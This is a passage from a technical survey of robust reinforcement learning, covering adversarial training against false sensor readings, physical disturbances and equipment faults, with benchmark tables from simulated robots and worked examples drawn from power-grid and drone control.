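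Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, extend the idea to off-policy learning, which reuses stored experience from earlier versions of the policy and so needs much less simulation. ATLA fits this badly, because its adversary has to learn from a controller that holds still. Their solution, called VALT, relies on a symmetry: what the controller expects to gain from an action is what the adversary expects to lose. One value network can therefore serve both. The adversary follows from a formula:

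$$\nu(\hat{s} \mid s) \propto p(\hat{s} \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(-V(s,\hat{s})/\alpha_{\text{att}}\big)$$

Here $p$ is a uniform distribution over the permitted false states, and $V(s,\hat{s})$ is the controller's expected return if the true state is $s$ and it acts on $\hat{s}$. If two false states lead to returns of 8 and 10, an adversary with $\alpha_{\text{att}} = 1$ picks the more harmful one about seven times as often. With $\alpha_{\text{att}} = 10$, it picks the two almost equally often. Of the two versions of VALT, VALT-SOFT trains a network to follow this formula, and VALT-EPS mixes random false states with the worst one a gradient search finds.

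### Results on the same robots

Most of this research uses the same few simulated robots, which earn reward mainly by moving forward. In 2021, the best version of ATLA kept a return of 4,806 on HalfCheetah under the strongest attack in its tests. Later studies searched much harder for attacks, so that result is now mostly of historical interest. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 2,328 attackers against each controller, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200. They also rewrote the older methods in a common code base and tested each on its own.

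Each cell in the table gives the nominal return, the return under the strongest attack, and the name of that attack. RS trains its own estimate of action values and follows the gradient to a harmful reading. SA-RL is ATLA's learned adversary, PA-AD is the director method, and PGD is a gradient attack on the controller's own value network. The size limit is the largest error allowed on any normalised measurement.

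| Method | HalfCheetah, limit 0.15 | Hopper, limit 0.075 | Walker2d, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2026 tests, PPO* | | | |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 → 3,796 (RS) | 3,555 → 1,129 (SA-RL) | 6,129 → 401 (SA-RL) |
| ATLA | 5,401 → 343 (SA-RL) | 3,261 → 869 (RS) | 6,132 → 222 (RS) |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 (SA-RL) | 3,106 → 615 (RS) | 5,781 → 1,624 (RS) |
| WocaR | 5,666 → −89 (SA-RL) | 3,317 → 596 (RS) | 6,403 → 185 (RS) |
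| WocaR with smoothness | 4,786 → 4,397 (RS) | 3,147 → 1,151 (RS) | 4,800 → 4,444 (RS) |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 (PA-AD) | 2,600 → **1,569** (SA-RL) | 4,627 → 2,155 (SA-RL) |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → **4,802** (RS) | 2,276 → 1,074 (SA-RL) | 5,763 → 3,866 (SA-RL) |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 (SA-RL) | 2,617 → 1,487 (SA-RL) | 5,585 → **4,644** (PA-AD) |
| *2025 tests, off-policy* | | | |
| No robust training | 10,985 → −51 (SA-RL) | 3,199 → 2,979 (SA-RL) | 5,866 → 337 (PA-AD) |
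| VALT-EPS | 6,027 → 4,647 (PGD) | 3,297 → 3,212 (SA-RL) | 5,901 → 3,442 (PA-AD) |
| VALT-SOFT | 5,881 → 3,584 (SA-RL) | 3,228 → 2,986 (PGD) | 5,604 → 4,981 (PA-AD) |

The strongest 2026 results, in bold, come from two new approaches. Advis reweights runs already collected in ordinary training. Each action's weight is its probability under the worst permitted false measurements, divided by its probability when the controller took it. Multiplying these weights along a run estimates the return under attack without an adversary or more simulation. The RaC methods treat robustness as a constraint. The team chooses the largest acceptable loss under attack, and training raises the weight on the robustness penalty while the estimated loss is above that limit and lowers it otherwise. RaC-SA applies this to the smoothness penalty. RaC-Radial also uses an older loss function, Radial, which is calculated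 from the lowest probability an attack could give each good action and the highest it could give each bad one.

A controller can lose more of its return under attack than the acceptable loss set for training. For RaC-Radial on Hopper, the acceptable loss was set to 20 percent, but the return fell by 43 percent under the strongest attack. The formal guarantee no longer applies because the training procedure replaces the constants in the bound with estimates from recent runs and rescales the penalty.

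WocaR's reputation seems to have depended heavily on the smoothness penalty usually used with it. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, WocaR lost almost all of its nominal return without the penalty but kept more than 90 percent with it. Andam and colleagues explain why the two might work well together. Their upper bound on the loss under attack contains both WocaR's objective and the smoothness term.

The 2025 and 2026 rows are not directly comparable because the attackers and the underlying learning algorithms differ. On Hopper, the off-policy controller kept 93 percent of its return without robust training, so a team comparing robust methods should first test its ordinary algorithm under attack. VALT wasn't always the best method even in its own tests, where off-policy learning with only a smoothness penalty kept a return of 5,180 on Walker2d.

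The bold figures are also somewhat optimistic. The 2026 studies trained many versions of each method and reported the one that did best under attack, while Nakanishi and colleagues reported the median of several training runs. Some controllers' scores varied widely. RaC-Radial's score of 4,644 on Walker2d, for example, has a standard deviation of 1,333.

### What robustness costs

Training time is the smaller cost. In the importance-sampling study, Andam and colleagues measured these times on HalfCheetah, all for two million simulator steps:

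| Method | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1.2 |
| Advis, with batches close to the others' size | 1.7 |
| Smoothness penalty | 2.2 |
| WocaR | 2.5 |
| ATLA | 2.5 |
| PA-ATLA | 4.6 |

RaC-SA took 2.5 hours and RaC-Radial took 3.0. These robots are quick to simulate, which makes ATLA's training time look better than it would on a slower simulator. On a slow grid simulator, the extra runs for the adversary would add more time than the network calculations. Nakanishi and colleagues trained ATLA for ten million steps on HalfCheetah and VALT for one million. Searching for attacks took far more computing time than training did, at about 1,380 processor-hours for each method on each robot in the 2026 tests.

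The loss of nominal performance can be severe. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary. Training against the adversary lowered nominal return by 32 percent on Hopper, 56 percent on Walker2d, 68 percent on Ant and 72 percent on HalfCheetah, but it raised the worst return under attack on HalfCheetah from −213 to 1,079. VALT-EPS lowered nominal return less, but its return on HalfCheetah was still 45 percent below the ordinary controller's.

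Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. It is unavoidable in the three-state example, because the adversary can make a state look like one that needs the opposite action. Li and colleagues study the case where no permitted false state changes which action is best. In that case, one policy is optimal both with and without the adversary, so in principle a controller can be robust without the loss. They attribute the loss in practice to training. A strong adversary creates many policies that no small adjustment can improve, and gradient methods get stuck at them even though much better policies exist. They propose varying the adversary's strength during training.

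For a grid, the answer probably depends on the operating point. At 60 percent loading, a 5-point error is unlikely to change the right action, so a large nominal loss there would suggest a training problem. Near the limit, the same error can change the right action, so a cautious controller will lose some nominal performance.

### Reading the training curves

Most teams plot nominal return, but a controller can score well on it and still fail completely under attack. In the 2026 tests, WocaR had the highest nominal returns on both HalfCheetah and Walker2d of the six methods in the importance-sampling study, but its returns under attack were close to zero. The team also needs a curve that shows the return against an adversary newly trained for the current controller. The adversary from training isn't enough, because the controller may have learned to beat only that one.

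If both curves flatten early at a low level, the adversary is probably too strong for the controller to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes this danger. Nakanishi and colleagues saw this problem on Ant, where VALT-SOFT became too pessimistic to learn when every observation was false. Attacking about half of the observations generally worked well. Another remedy is to start with a small error limit and increase it gradually. Advis does this partly because its weights can otherwise shrink to zero or explode, making training unstable.

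If the nominal curve rises while the second one stays low, the adversary is too weak or the penalty too small. One run is rarely enough to establish this. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* trained 21 controllers for each setting and reported the one with median robustness, because results varied widely between runs.

### When memory helps

A controller that remembers earlier observations can sometimes work out that the current one is false. Against a fixed adversary, the controller is acting on incomplete information, so the best policy generally depends on the history. The ATLA study gives the example of a small maze where the adversary can report a square next to the true one. The best ordinary policy repeatedly walks into a trap, while a policy with eight memory states reaches the goal almost as reliably as if there were no adversary.

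Memory can help even when the observations are worthless. In the three-state ring, a controller could draw a number from 0 to 2 at random, move that many times, and stay from then on. It would earn about 66 from every starting state, compared with 50 for the coin flip. It never uses an observation, but it has to remember how many moves it has made.

On the robots, ATLA's results improved when the controller used an LSTM, a network with memory. These are the returns under the strongest attack in the 2021 tests:

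| Training | Memory | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | −660 | 636 | 1,086 | −872 |
| Ordinary | Yes | −886 | 784 | 1,259 | −513 |
| ATLA | No | 2,170 | 976 | 2,213 | 33 |
| ATLA | Yes | 2,485 | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 |
| ATLA with smoothness penalty | Yes | 4,806 | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 |

Memory helped little without an adversary in training, presumably because the controller never had to learn to discount false measurements. On Ant, which has the most measurements, the smoothness penalty contributed far more than memory did.

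A designer can also build the reasoning in as a filter that tracks every true value consistent with the readings so far. For example, a loading sensor might have errors of up to 0.05, on a line whose loading normally changes by at most 0.02 per step. A reading of 1.02 puts the true loading between 0.97 and 1.07. If the next reading is 0.92, that reading alone puts the loading between 0.87 and 0.97. But the loading can't have fallen below 0.95 in one step, so the filter narrows the range to between 0.95 and 0.97, which is high enough that the controller may need to act.

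The filter works only if the false readings contradict each other or the physics. An adversary that under-reports the loading by a steady 0.05 creates no contradiction, so neither memory nor filtering of that one sensor would reveal it. The assumption that changes are slow also fails when a line is lost and the flows jump. If the filter still applied the limit of 0.02, it would reject accurate readings when the controller most needed them.

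## Training against disturbances to the physical system

A controller with perfectly accurate sensors must still cope when something pushes, cuts or alters the system it runs. To train for this, researchers let the adversary disturb the dynamics or the controller's commands but not its measurements. Most of the evidence again comes from simulated robots, where the disturbance is usually a push.

### Two learners with opposite rewards

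Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, reasoned that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, a robot moves as though something were pushing back on its feet. They therefore trained an adversary to apply forces, so they did not have to list every parameter that might be wrong.

At each step the controller chooses an action $a_t$ with its policy $\pi$, and the adversary chooses a force $w_t$ with its own policy $\psi$. The next state depends on both. The controller receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$, so the game is zero-sum:

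$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\psi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, w_t)\Big]$$

Solving this exactly takes too long for a large problem, so the controller and the adversary take turns training, as in ATLA's loop for false measurements. The controller trains for a set number of rounds against a frozen adversary, then the adversary trains against a frozen controller, and the cycle repeats until neither improves.

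The adversary can have powers that the controller lacks. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the adversary pushed the foot. It learned to push horizontally while the robot was in the air and to reduce the foot's grip while the foot was on the ground.

For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers with an adversary and 50 without one. In tests without disturbances, the best adversarially trained controller scored higher than the best ordinary one on HalfCheetah (5,444 to 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 to 5,418), and about the same on Hopper. The adversarially trained controllers also performed better when body mass and floor friction differed from their training values. Later studies found the method much less dependable, so these results are now mostly of historical interest.

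The adversary can also be another machine, as in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020), where one robot arm learned to pick up a block while a second arm learned to get in its way. Against the trained second arm, the controller trained this way succeeded about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for a normally trained controller. When the second arm moved at random, the controller trained against an adversary succeeded just over 64 percent of the time, slightly less often than the normally trained one.

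### Tampering with the controller's commands

In action-robust training, which Tessler, Efroni and Mannor proposed in 2019, the adversary interferes with the command on its way to the system. It either replaces the command some of the time or shifts it a little every time. If $a$ is the controller's command, $w$ is the adversary's and $\lambda$ is the adversary's share of control, the system receives

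$$a' = \begin{cases} w & \text{with probability } \lambda \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{or} \qquad a' = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\, w$$

Suppose a grid controller orders 50 more megawatts from a generator, the adversary orders 50 fewer, and $\lambda = 0.1$. With replacement, the generator receives the adversary's order one time in ten. With shifting, it always receives an order for 40 more. The average order is 40 more megawatts in both cases, but only replacement trains the controller to recover from a completely wrong command. Replacement is also the only option for switching actions, because a breaker is either open or closed.

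The method adds only one parameter, $\lambda$. It models a faulty actuator or a hijacked command channel fairly well, but it models the loss of a line poorly, as any altered action would.

### Why taking turns can fail

In the earlier example of lines A and B, the controller does best to pick a line at random, but training it and the adversary in turns may never teach it to do so. The adversary learns to cut A, the controller switches to B, and the adversary then learns to cut B. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, even though each update is a correct response to an opponent whose policy is held fixed.

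A worse failure is possible, in which training makes a working controller unstable. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show it in a system with a single number $x$ as its state:

$$x_{t+1} = 2.7\,x_t - 0.45\,u_t - 0.15\,w_t, \qquad \text{cost per step} = x_t^2 + u_t^2 - 2.07\,w_t^2$$

The controller chooses $u$ to keep the total cost low, and the adversary chooses $w$ to make it high. The last term penalizes the adversary for making $w$ large. Both act in proportion to the state, with $u = -Kx$ and $w = -Lx$, so each step multiplies the state by $2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L$. The system is stable if that factor lies between −1 and 1.

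With $K = -4.6$ and no adversary, the factor is 0.63, so any deviation soon dies away. The adversary is then trained against this controller. A steady push of size 1 holds the state about 0.41 away from zero, which adds $(1 + 4.6^2) \times 0.41^2 \approx 3.6$ to the cost at every step, while the adversary's penalty for the push is only 2.07. The adversary therefore gains by pushing forever, so its training never settles, and $L$ grows until the system is unstable.

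A better starting point, $K = -6.6$, avoids this. No pattern of pushing can keep raising the cost by more than the adversary's penalty for pushing, and the adversary settles at $L = -2.56$. But if the team then freezes the adversary and trains the controller for long enough, the system becomes unstable anyway. The frozen adversary pushes in proportion to $x$, so the cost per step is about $(1 + K^2 - 13.6)\,x^2$, where the 13.6 comes from the adversary's penalty. At $K = -3$ this cost is negative, and it falls further as the state moves away from zero. Training therefore weakens the control until the state grows without limit.

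Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that a different schedule works for linear systems with quadratic costs. It starts with a controller that already withstands the worst adversary, then alternates one small controller update with full retraining of the adversary. People training neural networks often do nearly the reverse. In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Wang, Nair and Althoff gave the controller ten rounds of updates for each round the learned adversary got.

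The two schedules conflict less than they seem to. The proof requires a controller that can already withstand the worst adversary, which a new neural network can't do. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* notes that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. Fully retraining the adversary early would therefore leave the controller with only failures to learn from. The example also penalises the adversary for its pushes, whereas Pinto and colleagues cap their size, so the exact failure may not occur in their method. The example still shows that training for long against a frozen opponent works poorly.

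### Making the game easier to learn

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) introduces QARL, which starts with an adversary that acts at random and gradually makes it more skilful. The adversary picks disturbances with the same kind of formula that VALT uses for false states. Its choices are nearly random when the temperature $\tau$ is high, and it picks the most harmful disturbance when $\tau$ is close to zero. QARL lowers $\tau$ automatically as the controller improves.

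A curriculum can change what the controller learns as well as how fast it learns. *LiRA* (2024) automatically tuned the disturbance for a walking robot and kept it near ordinary noise for the first half of training. At that stage, the robot responded to a push by stiffening its joints and staying in place. After training with stronger disturbances, it loosened its joints and walked in the direction of the push.

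**Critic ensembles.** A critic is a network that estimates the return an action will lead to. Its estimates become unreliable when the adversary keeps changing. Many algorithms train two critics and use the lower estimate, which can undervalue good actions so much that a controller under attack doesn't try them. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains five critics and uses their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The multiple falls from 1 to about 0.2 during training. If the critics estimate 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the combined value is 11.6 at the start and 10.3 at the end, whereas the lowest estimate is 8. Adding critics beyond about five didn't reliably improve performance.

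**Risk-sensitive adversaries.** The same team's *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the adversary the reward $-(r + R(s))$, where $R(s)$ grows as the robot gets closer to losing control, for example when its torso drops below a set height. The adversary therefore loses reward when the robot is about to fall, and learns to attack it in steadier states. The method, RACER, also penalises disagreement between two critics. Training became unstable when the team reversed the rule so that the adversary attacked harder in risky states.

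I'd be wary of this for security work, because a real attacker would strike precisely when the system is fragile.

Both studies froze each finished controller and trained a new adversary against it. These are the returns, with the reported spread over five training runs. Each simulator run lasts 500 steps.

| Training method | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues' method | 258 ± 50 | 268 ± 52 |
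| Hand-designed curriculum (CAT) | 229 ± 24 | 193 ± 14 |
| Bounded-rationality curriculum (QARL) | 254 ± 47 | 293 ± 42 |
| Risk-sensitive adversary (RACER) | 300 ± 47 | 310 ± 27 |
| Critic ensemble (UACER) | 342 ± 8 | 313 ± 30 |

Of these methods, the critic ensemble has the strongest evidence. Its lead was larger on two harder tasks. It scored 97 on Hopper-Hop, where no other method in its tests exceeded 16. On a pole-balancing task with few rewards, it scored 335 and the next best method scored 111. QARL did no better than the 2017 method on Walker-Run, although Reddi and colleagues report that it was more robust in their own tests.

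RACER and UACER come from separate papers, and I would not read much into the small gap on Cheetah-Run. The same spread figures appear as standard errors in one paper and standard deviations in the other. Neither paper includes an attack on a controller trained without an adversary, so the table can't show how much adversarial training improved on ordinary training.

A controller trained against one adversary may remain weak against others. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains a group of adversaries and updates only the few that currently do the most harm. Updating the whole group worked badly, even when the test used the most harmful adversary from that group. Training with a single adversary was enough for simple noise on the actions, and the group helped mainly against learned attacks.

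**A fixed adversary.** If the adversary is trained first and then frozen, it doesn't change while the controller trains, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can be used. Pan and colleagues used a fixed adversary to disconnect lines in their grid study. Pinto and colleagues warn that the controller can overfit to such an opponent, and the linear example gives another reason for caution.

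Wang and colleagues replaced the learned adversary with a program that searches for situations in which the controller breaks a written safety rule. The controller operated a car's brakes, and the rule forbade hitting the car in front or driving backwards. They trained the controller for 200,000 steps before the first attack, because attacking earlier slowed learning. After that, the program searched for ten new behaviours for the car in front every ten rounds. They tested the controller on 28,037 scenarios built from recorded motorway traffic.

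| Training | Collisions, braking assistant | Collisions, cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 4.59% | 0.24% |
| Learned adversary | 2.70% | 0.17% |
| Search | 0.015% | 0 |

The braking assistant's collisions fell from nearly 1,300 to about four. Wang and colleagues explain that a learned adversary looks for low reward, which doesn't always mean danger, whereas the search looks directly for collisions. A grid team could search in the same way for sequences of outages that start a cascade. The test traffic was not adversarial, though, so these figures don't measure resistance to a deliberate attacker.

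A controller can also be trained without an adversary. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* relies on an equivalence between the zero-sum game and training one controller to maximise an exponential utility, $-\tfrac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta R}]$, where $R$ is the return and $\theta$ sets the aversion to risk. With $\theta = 1$, a policy that returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has a utility of 2.3, though its average return is 9. The paper applies this approach to linear systems with quadratic costs.

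### How strong should the adversary be?

Training is ordinary if the adversary can apply no force, but no controller can do the task if the adversary can apply too much. Pinto and colleagues compare the limit on force to the fraction $\alpha$ in CVaR, because a stronger adversary makes the controller train on worse outcomes.

The specification should set the final limit on the strength of the disturbances. Robot studies usually can't do this because nobody has specified what their simulated walkers must withstand. Wu and colleagues, for instance, tuned the maximum force for each robot and capped it to stop the controller from collapsing. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a grid team that did the same would be setting the threat according to what its controller can handle.

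*Taming the Adversary* (2026) changes the objective so that the adversary gains nothing just by pushing harder. The adversary tries to maximise the ratio of the total cost to the total squared disturbance, so doubling the disturbance raises the ratio only if it more than quadruples the total cost. In the linear example, the worst ratio is 3.6 for $K = -4.6$ and 1.9 for $K = -6.6$, so this objective correctly ranks the second controller higher.

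### Attacks that leave something to learn

A single limit on disturbance strength applies equally in every state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. In open country, a strong disturbance does little lasting harm because the controller has room to recover. On the bridge, the same disturbance makes crossing practically impossible, however long the controller trains. If another route is only slightly worse, attacks near the bridge can usefully teach the controller to take that route. If the bridge is the only way, the attacks there have to be weak enough that the controller can still cross.

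The paper turns this into a rule about what an attack must leave achievable. Let $Q^{*}(s,a)$ be the best possible return after action $a$ in state $s$ with no attack, $Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the best possible under the worst permitted attack, and $Q^{\xi}(s,a)$ the best possible under an attack $\xi$. The attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if

$$Q^{\xi}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

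If the return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, $\alpha = 0.6$ allows only attacks under which some controller could still get a return of at least 68. Setting $\alpha = 0$ excludes none of the permitted attacks, and $\alpha = 1$ excludes all but the harmless ones. The current controller may do much worse than 68, because the rule considers only the best controller for each attack.

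The choice of $\alpha$ also determines how much performance in normal conditions the controller will give up for safety. The controller chooses a safer option when the gain in the worst case exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in normal conditions, apart from a correction that shrinks as the attacks get smaller. If the detour around the bridge reduces performance in normal conditions by 10, the controller takes it only if it improves the worst case by more than 15 at $\alpha = 0.6$, or more than about 4.3 at $\alpha = 0.3$.

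If the permitted attacks are so strong that the worst one removes all reward on every route, all routes are equally bad in the worst case. The controller therefore keeps its normal route and won't learn to avoid the bridge, though it may learn to recover from disturbances.

The paper tests the rule on a small grid, where the controller must reach a goal worth +1 while the adversary alters its movements. It must also avoid squares that carry a penalty of 1 and end the run. A standard worst-case method produced a controller so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the controller reached the goal while still accounting for the uncertainty.

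A neural network needs approximations, because nobody can compute the best possible returns:

1. A slowly updated copy of the controller stands in for the best one.
2. One critic estimates that copy's return for any attack strength at the current step, assuming later attacks follow the rule. Another estimates the return at constant strengths, which gives the two ends of the scale: no attack and the strongest attack.
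3. At each step, the program tries 40 strengths and finds the largest one that keeps the estimated return above the threshold.
4. It draws the actual strength at random, with a 99 percent chance of staying below that value. A standard attack method supplies the direction.
5. The controller and the critics learn from the results, and the loop repeats.

The draw in step 4 tends to produce weak attacks. Before any cap applies, their average strength is about a fifth of the largest value allowed.

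The neural-network tests covered only false measurements, on HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting. The controllers trained normally for 20 million steps and under attack for 30 million. Values of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. The paper leaves attacks on the dynamics to future work, so its only evidence on disturbances to the physical system comes from the small grid.

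| Attack strength in training | Result in tests at strengths from 0 to 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Good near the training strength, worse at others |
| Random, up to a limit | Good over a wider range |
| Reward-preserving, $\alpha = 0.6$ | Highest or close to highest throughout, including with no attack |

The paper plots these returns but doesn't tabulate them, so the size of the gain is hard to state. Controllers trained at one fixed strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength. The team chose $\alpha$ and the limits by trying many combinations in similar tests, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

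### When random parameters are enough

Domain randomisation takes much less computation than training against a learned adversary, because there is no second learner and no unstable game between the two. The physical parameters usually stay fixed within an episode, so the task is also more likely to remain solvable.

Randomising parameters gives a controller little training on rare, harmful combinations. If the controller fails only when three independent parameters are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, it meets that case in one episode out of 1,000. Randomisation also does not time disturbances for the worst moment.

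Randomisation is probably enough when the uncertain quantities, such as a generator's response speed, are few, change slowly or not at all, and have measurable ranges. It is a weak defence against an attacker who can choose when and where to act. Even then, a team should try it first, because training against a learned adversary is worth the extra effort only if it works better than randomisation. The same approach works for randomly chosen component faults, which the next section covers.

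### A practical order of work

1. Train without disturbances until the controller does its normal job well.
2. Randomise the uncertain parameters and continue training.
3. Train a new adversary against the frozen controller, at the full strength in the specification. If the controller copes, stop here.
4. Otherwise, add a learned adversary at low strength. Give the controller several updates for each one the adversary gets.
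5. Raise the strength towards the specified limit as the controller improves, and save copies of the adversary along the way.
6. If the returns swing widely, add more critics. If failures cluster in a few fragile states, weaken the attacks there for a while.
7. Finish at full strength in every state. If training never gets that far, record the strength it reached.

The team can often tell from the training runs what is going wrong:

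| Sign | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes end soon after the first disturbance, with similar scores | Adversary too strong | Lower the limit or attack less often |
| Learned disturbances do no more harm than random ones of the same size | Adversary too weak | Train it for longer, then raise the limit |
| The controller loses to saved adversaries that it used to beat | The two are going in circles | Mix the saved adversaries into training |
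| The adversary repeats one attack, while new adversaries find others | Adversary stuck | Restart it several times and keep the most harmful versions |

In the robot-arm study, the trained adversary arm lowered the ordinary controller's success rate by about 30 percentage points more than a randomly moving arm did, so it was clearly strong enough. On Walker-Run, Wu and colleagues found that an unrestricted adversary was too strong. Many of the robot's recorded states had a low torso and almost no forward speed, which means it spent much of its training on the ground.

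Short episodes can also mean that no controller could have survived the disturbance, so the team should run the earlier check for unsurvivable attacks before lowering the limit.

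## Training for equipment faults

Equipment faults, such as a worn motor, don't adapt to the controller, so training for them doesn't require a learned adversary. The simulator can instead choose a fault at random for each episode. Designers disagree about whether the controller should receive information about the fault and, if so, from what source.

If one rotor of a four-rotor drone delivers only 70 percent of the thrust ordered from it, the drone tips towards that rotor and sinks. To restore a level hover, the controller has to order about 1.43 times the usual thrust (1/0.7) from the weak rotor. Researchers have tried four main designs for producing this correction.

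| Design | Data flow in operation | Extra information in training | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for every fault | Sensors → policy → motors | None, or the true fault for the value network only | The same compromise for every fault |
| Separate detector | Sensors and commands → detector → fault estimate → policy | The true fault | Late, false or wrong alarm |
| Inference from history | Recent readings and commands → encoder → summary → policy | The true physical parameters, or the next reading | Too little data just after the fault |
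| Learned correction | Conventional command + policy's correction → motors | Any of the above | Correction too small for the fault |

### One policy for every fault

In the simplest design, the policy receives only its ordinary measurements, in training and in operation, and learns behaviour that works tolerably across all the simulated faults. It uses no fault detector, so there can be no late detections or false alarms, but the policy has to compromise. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAVEN* that this compromise makes drones fly more cautiously than their equipment requires.

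Ordinary feedback can let a controller withstand some faults it wasn't trained for. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) tested a policy with its four thrusters at 80, 90, 85 and 110 percent of their normal force, a combination it had never encountered. The policy still recovered from considerable pushes, though not from as many as with healthy thrusters. A conventional controller that planned ahead using a model of a healthy drone failed in almost every test. The comparison is a little unfair because that controller should do much better with an estimate of the fault.

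Privileged training gives part of the training program information that the finished controller will not have. PPO trains a value network alongside the policy and discards it afterwards, so the value network can receive the true fault without the finished controller needing that information. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) tested this on a simulated floating platform with eight thrusters and a reaction wheel (a motor-driven flywheel that turns the platform). The platform had to reach a goal up to 3 metres away and stay within 5 centimetres of it for 50 steps. Up to four thrusters could be weak, dead or stuck open.

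Training signals are much noisier when the value network lacks fault information. Suppose healthy runs return 100, runs with four faults return 40, and the two are equally common. Without fault information, the value network predicts 70 for both. If a good action raises the return of a four-fault run to 50, training scores the action as 20 below expectation, although the result was 10 better than usual for those faults. Such errors average out over enough runs.

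These are the success rates with four faulty thrusters:

| Policy | Faults from the start | Faults appear at step 100 of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline trained without faults | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| With memory, ordinary value network (best of four) | 4.0% | Not tested |
| No memory, privileged value network | 66.4% | 61.0% |
| With memory, privileged value network (RAFT) | 70.2% | 64.7% |
| Oracle, whose policy also receives the true fault | 82.4% | 75.5% |

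The cleanest comparison is between the two policies with memory, which trained on the same faults and scored 4.0 and 70.2 percent. That gap is so large that poor training may explain part of it. Without the privileged value network, success rates varied by more than 13 percentage points between training runs even with only one faulty thruster. The baseline is harder to interpret because the paper mostly describes it as trained without faults but sometimes treats it as trained with them.

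The policy without memory can't identify which thruster has failed and can only respond to the drift that the fault causes. It still did nearly as well as RAFT, even when the faults appeared mid-run. Most of the fault tolerance therefore seems to come from steering in a way that works under many faults, with little diagnosis.

With one weakened thruster, RAFT succeeded in every test at every severity. With four weakened thrusters, it succeeded 96.2 percent of the time and the oracle 98.8 percent. With four dead thrusters, RAFT succeeded 52.2 percent of the time and the oracle 80.1 percent. Knowing the fault helped most when the platform had to rely entirely on its remaining thrusters. The platform's eight thrusters give it a lot of redundancy that a four-rotor drone doesn't have.

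### A separate detector

A detector compares how the machine moved with how a healthy one would have moved and estimates the fault from the difference. The system can then feed the estimate to the policy, use it to correct the commands directly, or switch to a controller prepared for that fault.

In *Neural Network-Based Fault Identification and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Fault-Tolerant Control*, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2025) give the policy fault estimates from FaultNet, an LSTM that estimates each actuator's loss of effectiveness and bias. FaultNet takes up about 550 kilobytes and computes each estimate in about 3 milliseconds. The paper says traditional methods take several seconds to converge, but the 3 milliseconds exclude the time FaultNet must wait for measurements that show the fault. In four simulated fault scenarios, the spacecraft reached its target orientation within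 20 seconds on average.

Training a policy only with true fault labels does not expose it to a detector's mistakes. *FT-WBC* (2026), a study of a legged robot, gives the policy true labels for the first 3,000 training iterations, while the detector's accuracy is still close to chance, and then switches to the detector's output.

Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, corrects a drone's commands directly. At each step, a program called an observer predicts the next readings, compares them with the real ones, and adjusts its estimate of the fault. The controller then subtracts the estimated fault from its command. If the fault changes by at most $\delta$ per step, the error $e_k$ in the combined estimate of the drone's state and the fault satisfies

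$$\|e_k\| \le M\rho^k \|e_0\| + \frac{M}{1-\rho}\,\delta$$

The constant $\rho$ is below 1 and sets how fast old errors die away, while the constant $M$ is at least 1. With $\rho = 0.75$ and $M = 1$, ten steps reduce the initial error to 6 percent of its original size. A steady fault leaves no lasting error, but one that changes by 0.01 per step can leave an error of 0.04. Outside disturbances also add to the error, so a gust of wind can look like a fault in a healthy motor.

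In simulation, the corrected controller followed its course better than an uncorrected one under three combinations of faults, including four actuator faults at once. The learning part trained only on the drone's heading and without faults, so the fault tolerance came from the observer.

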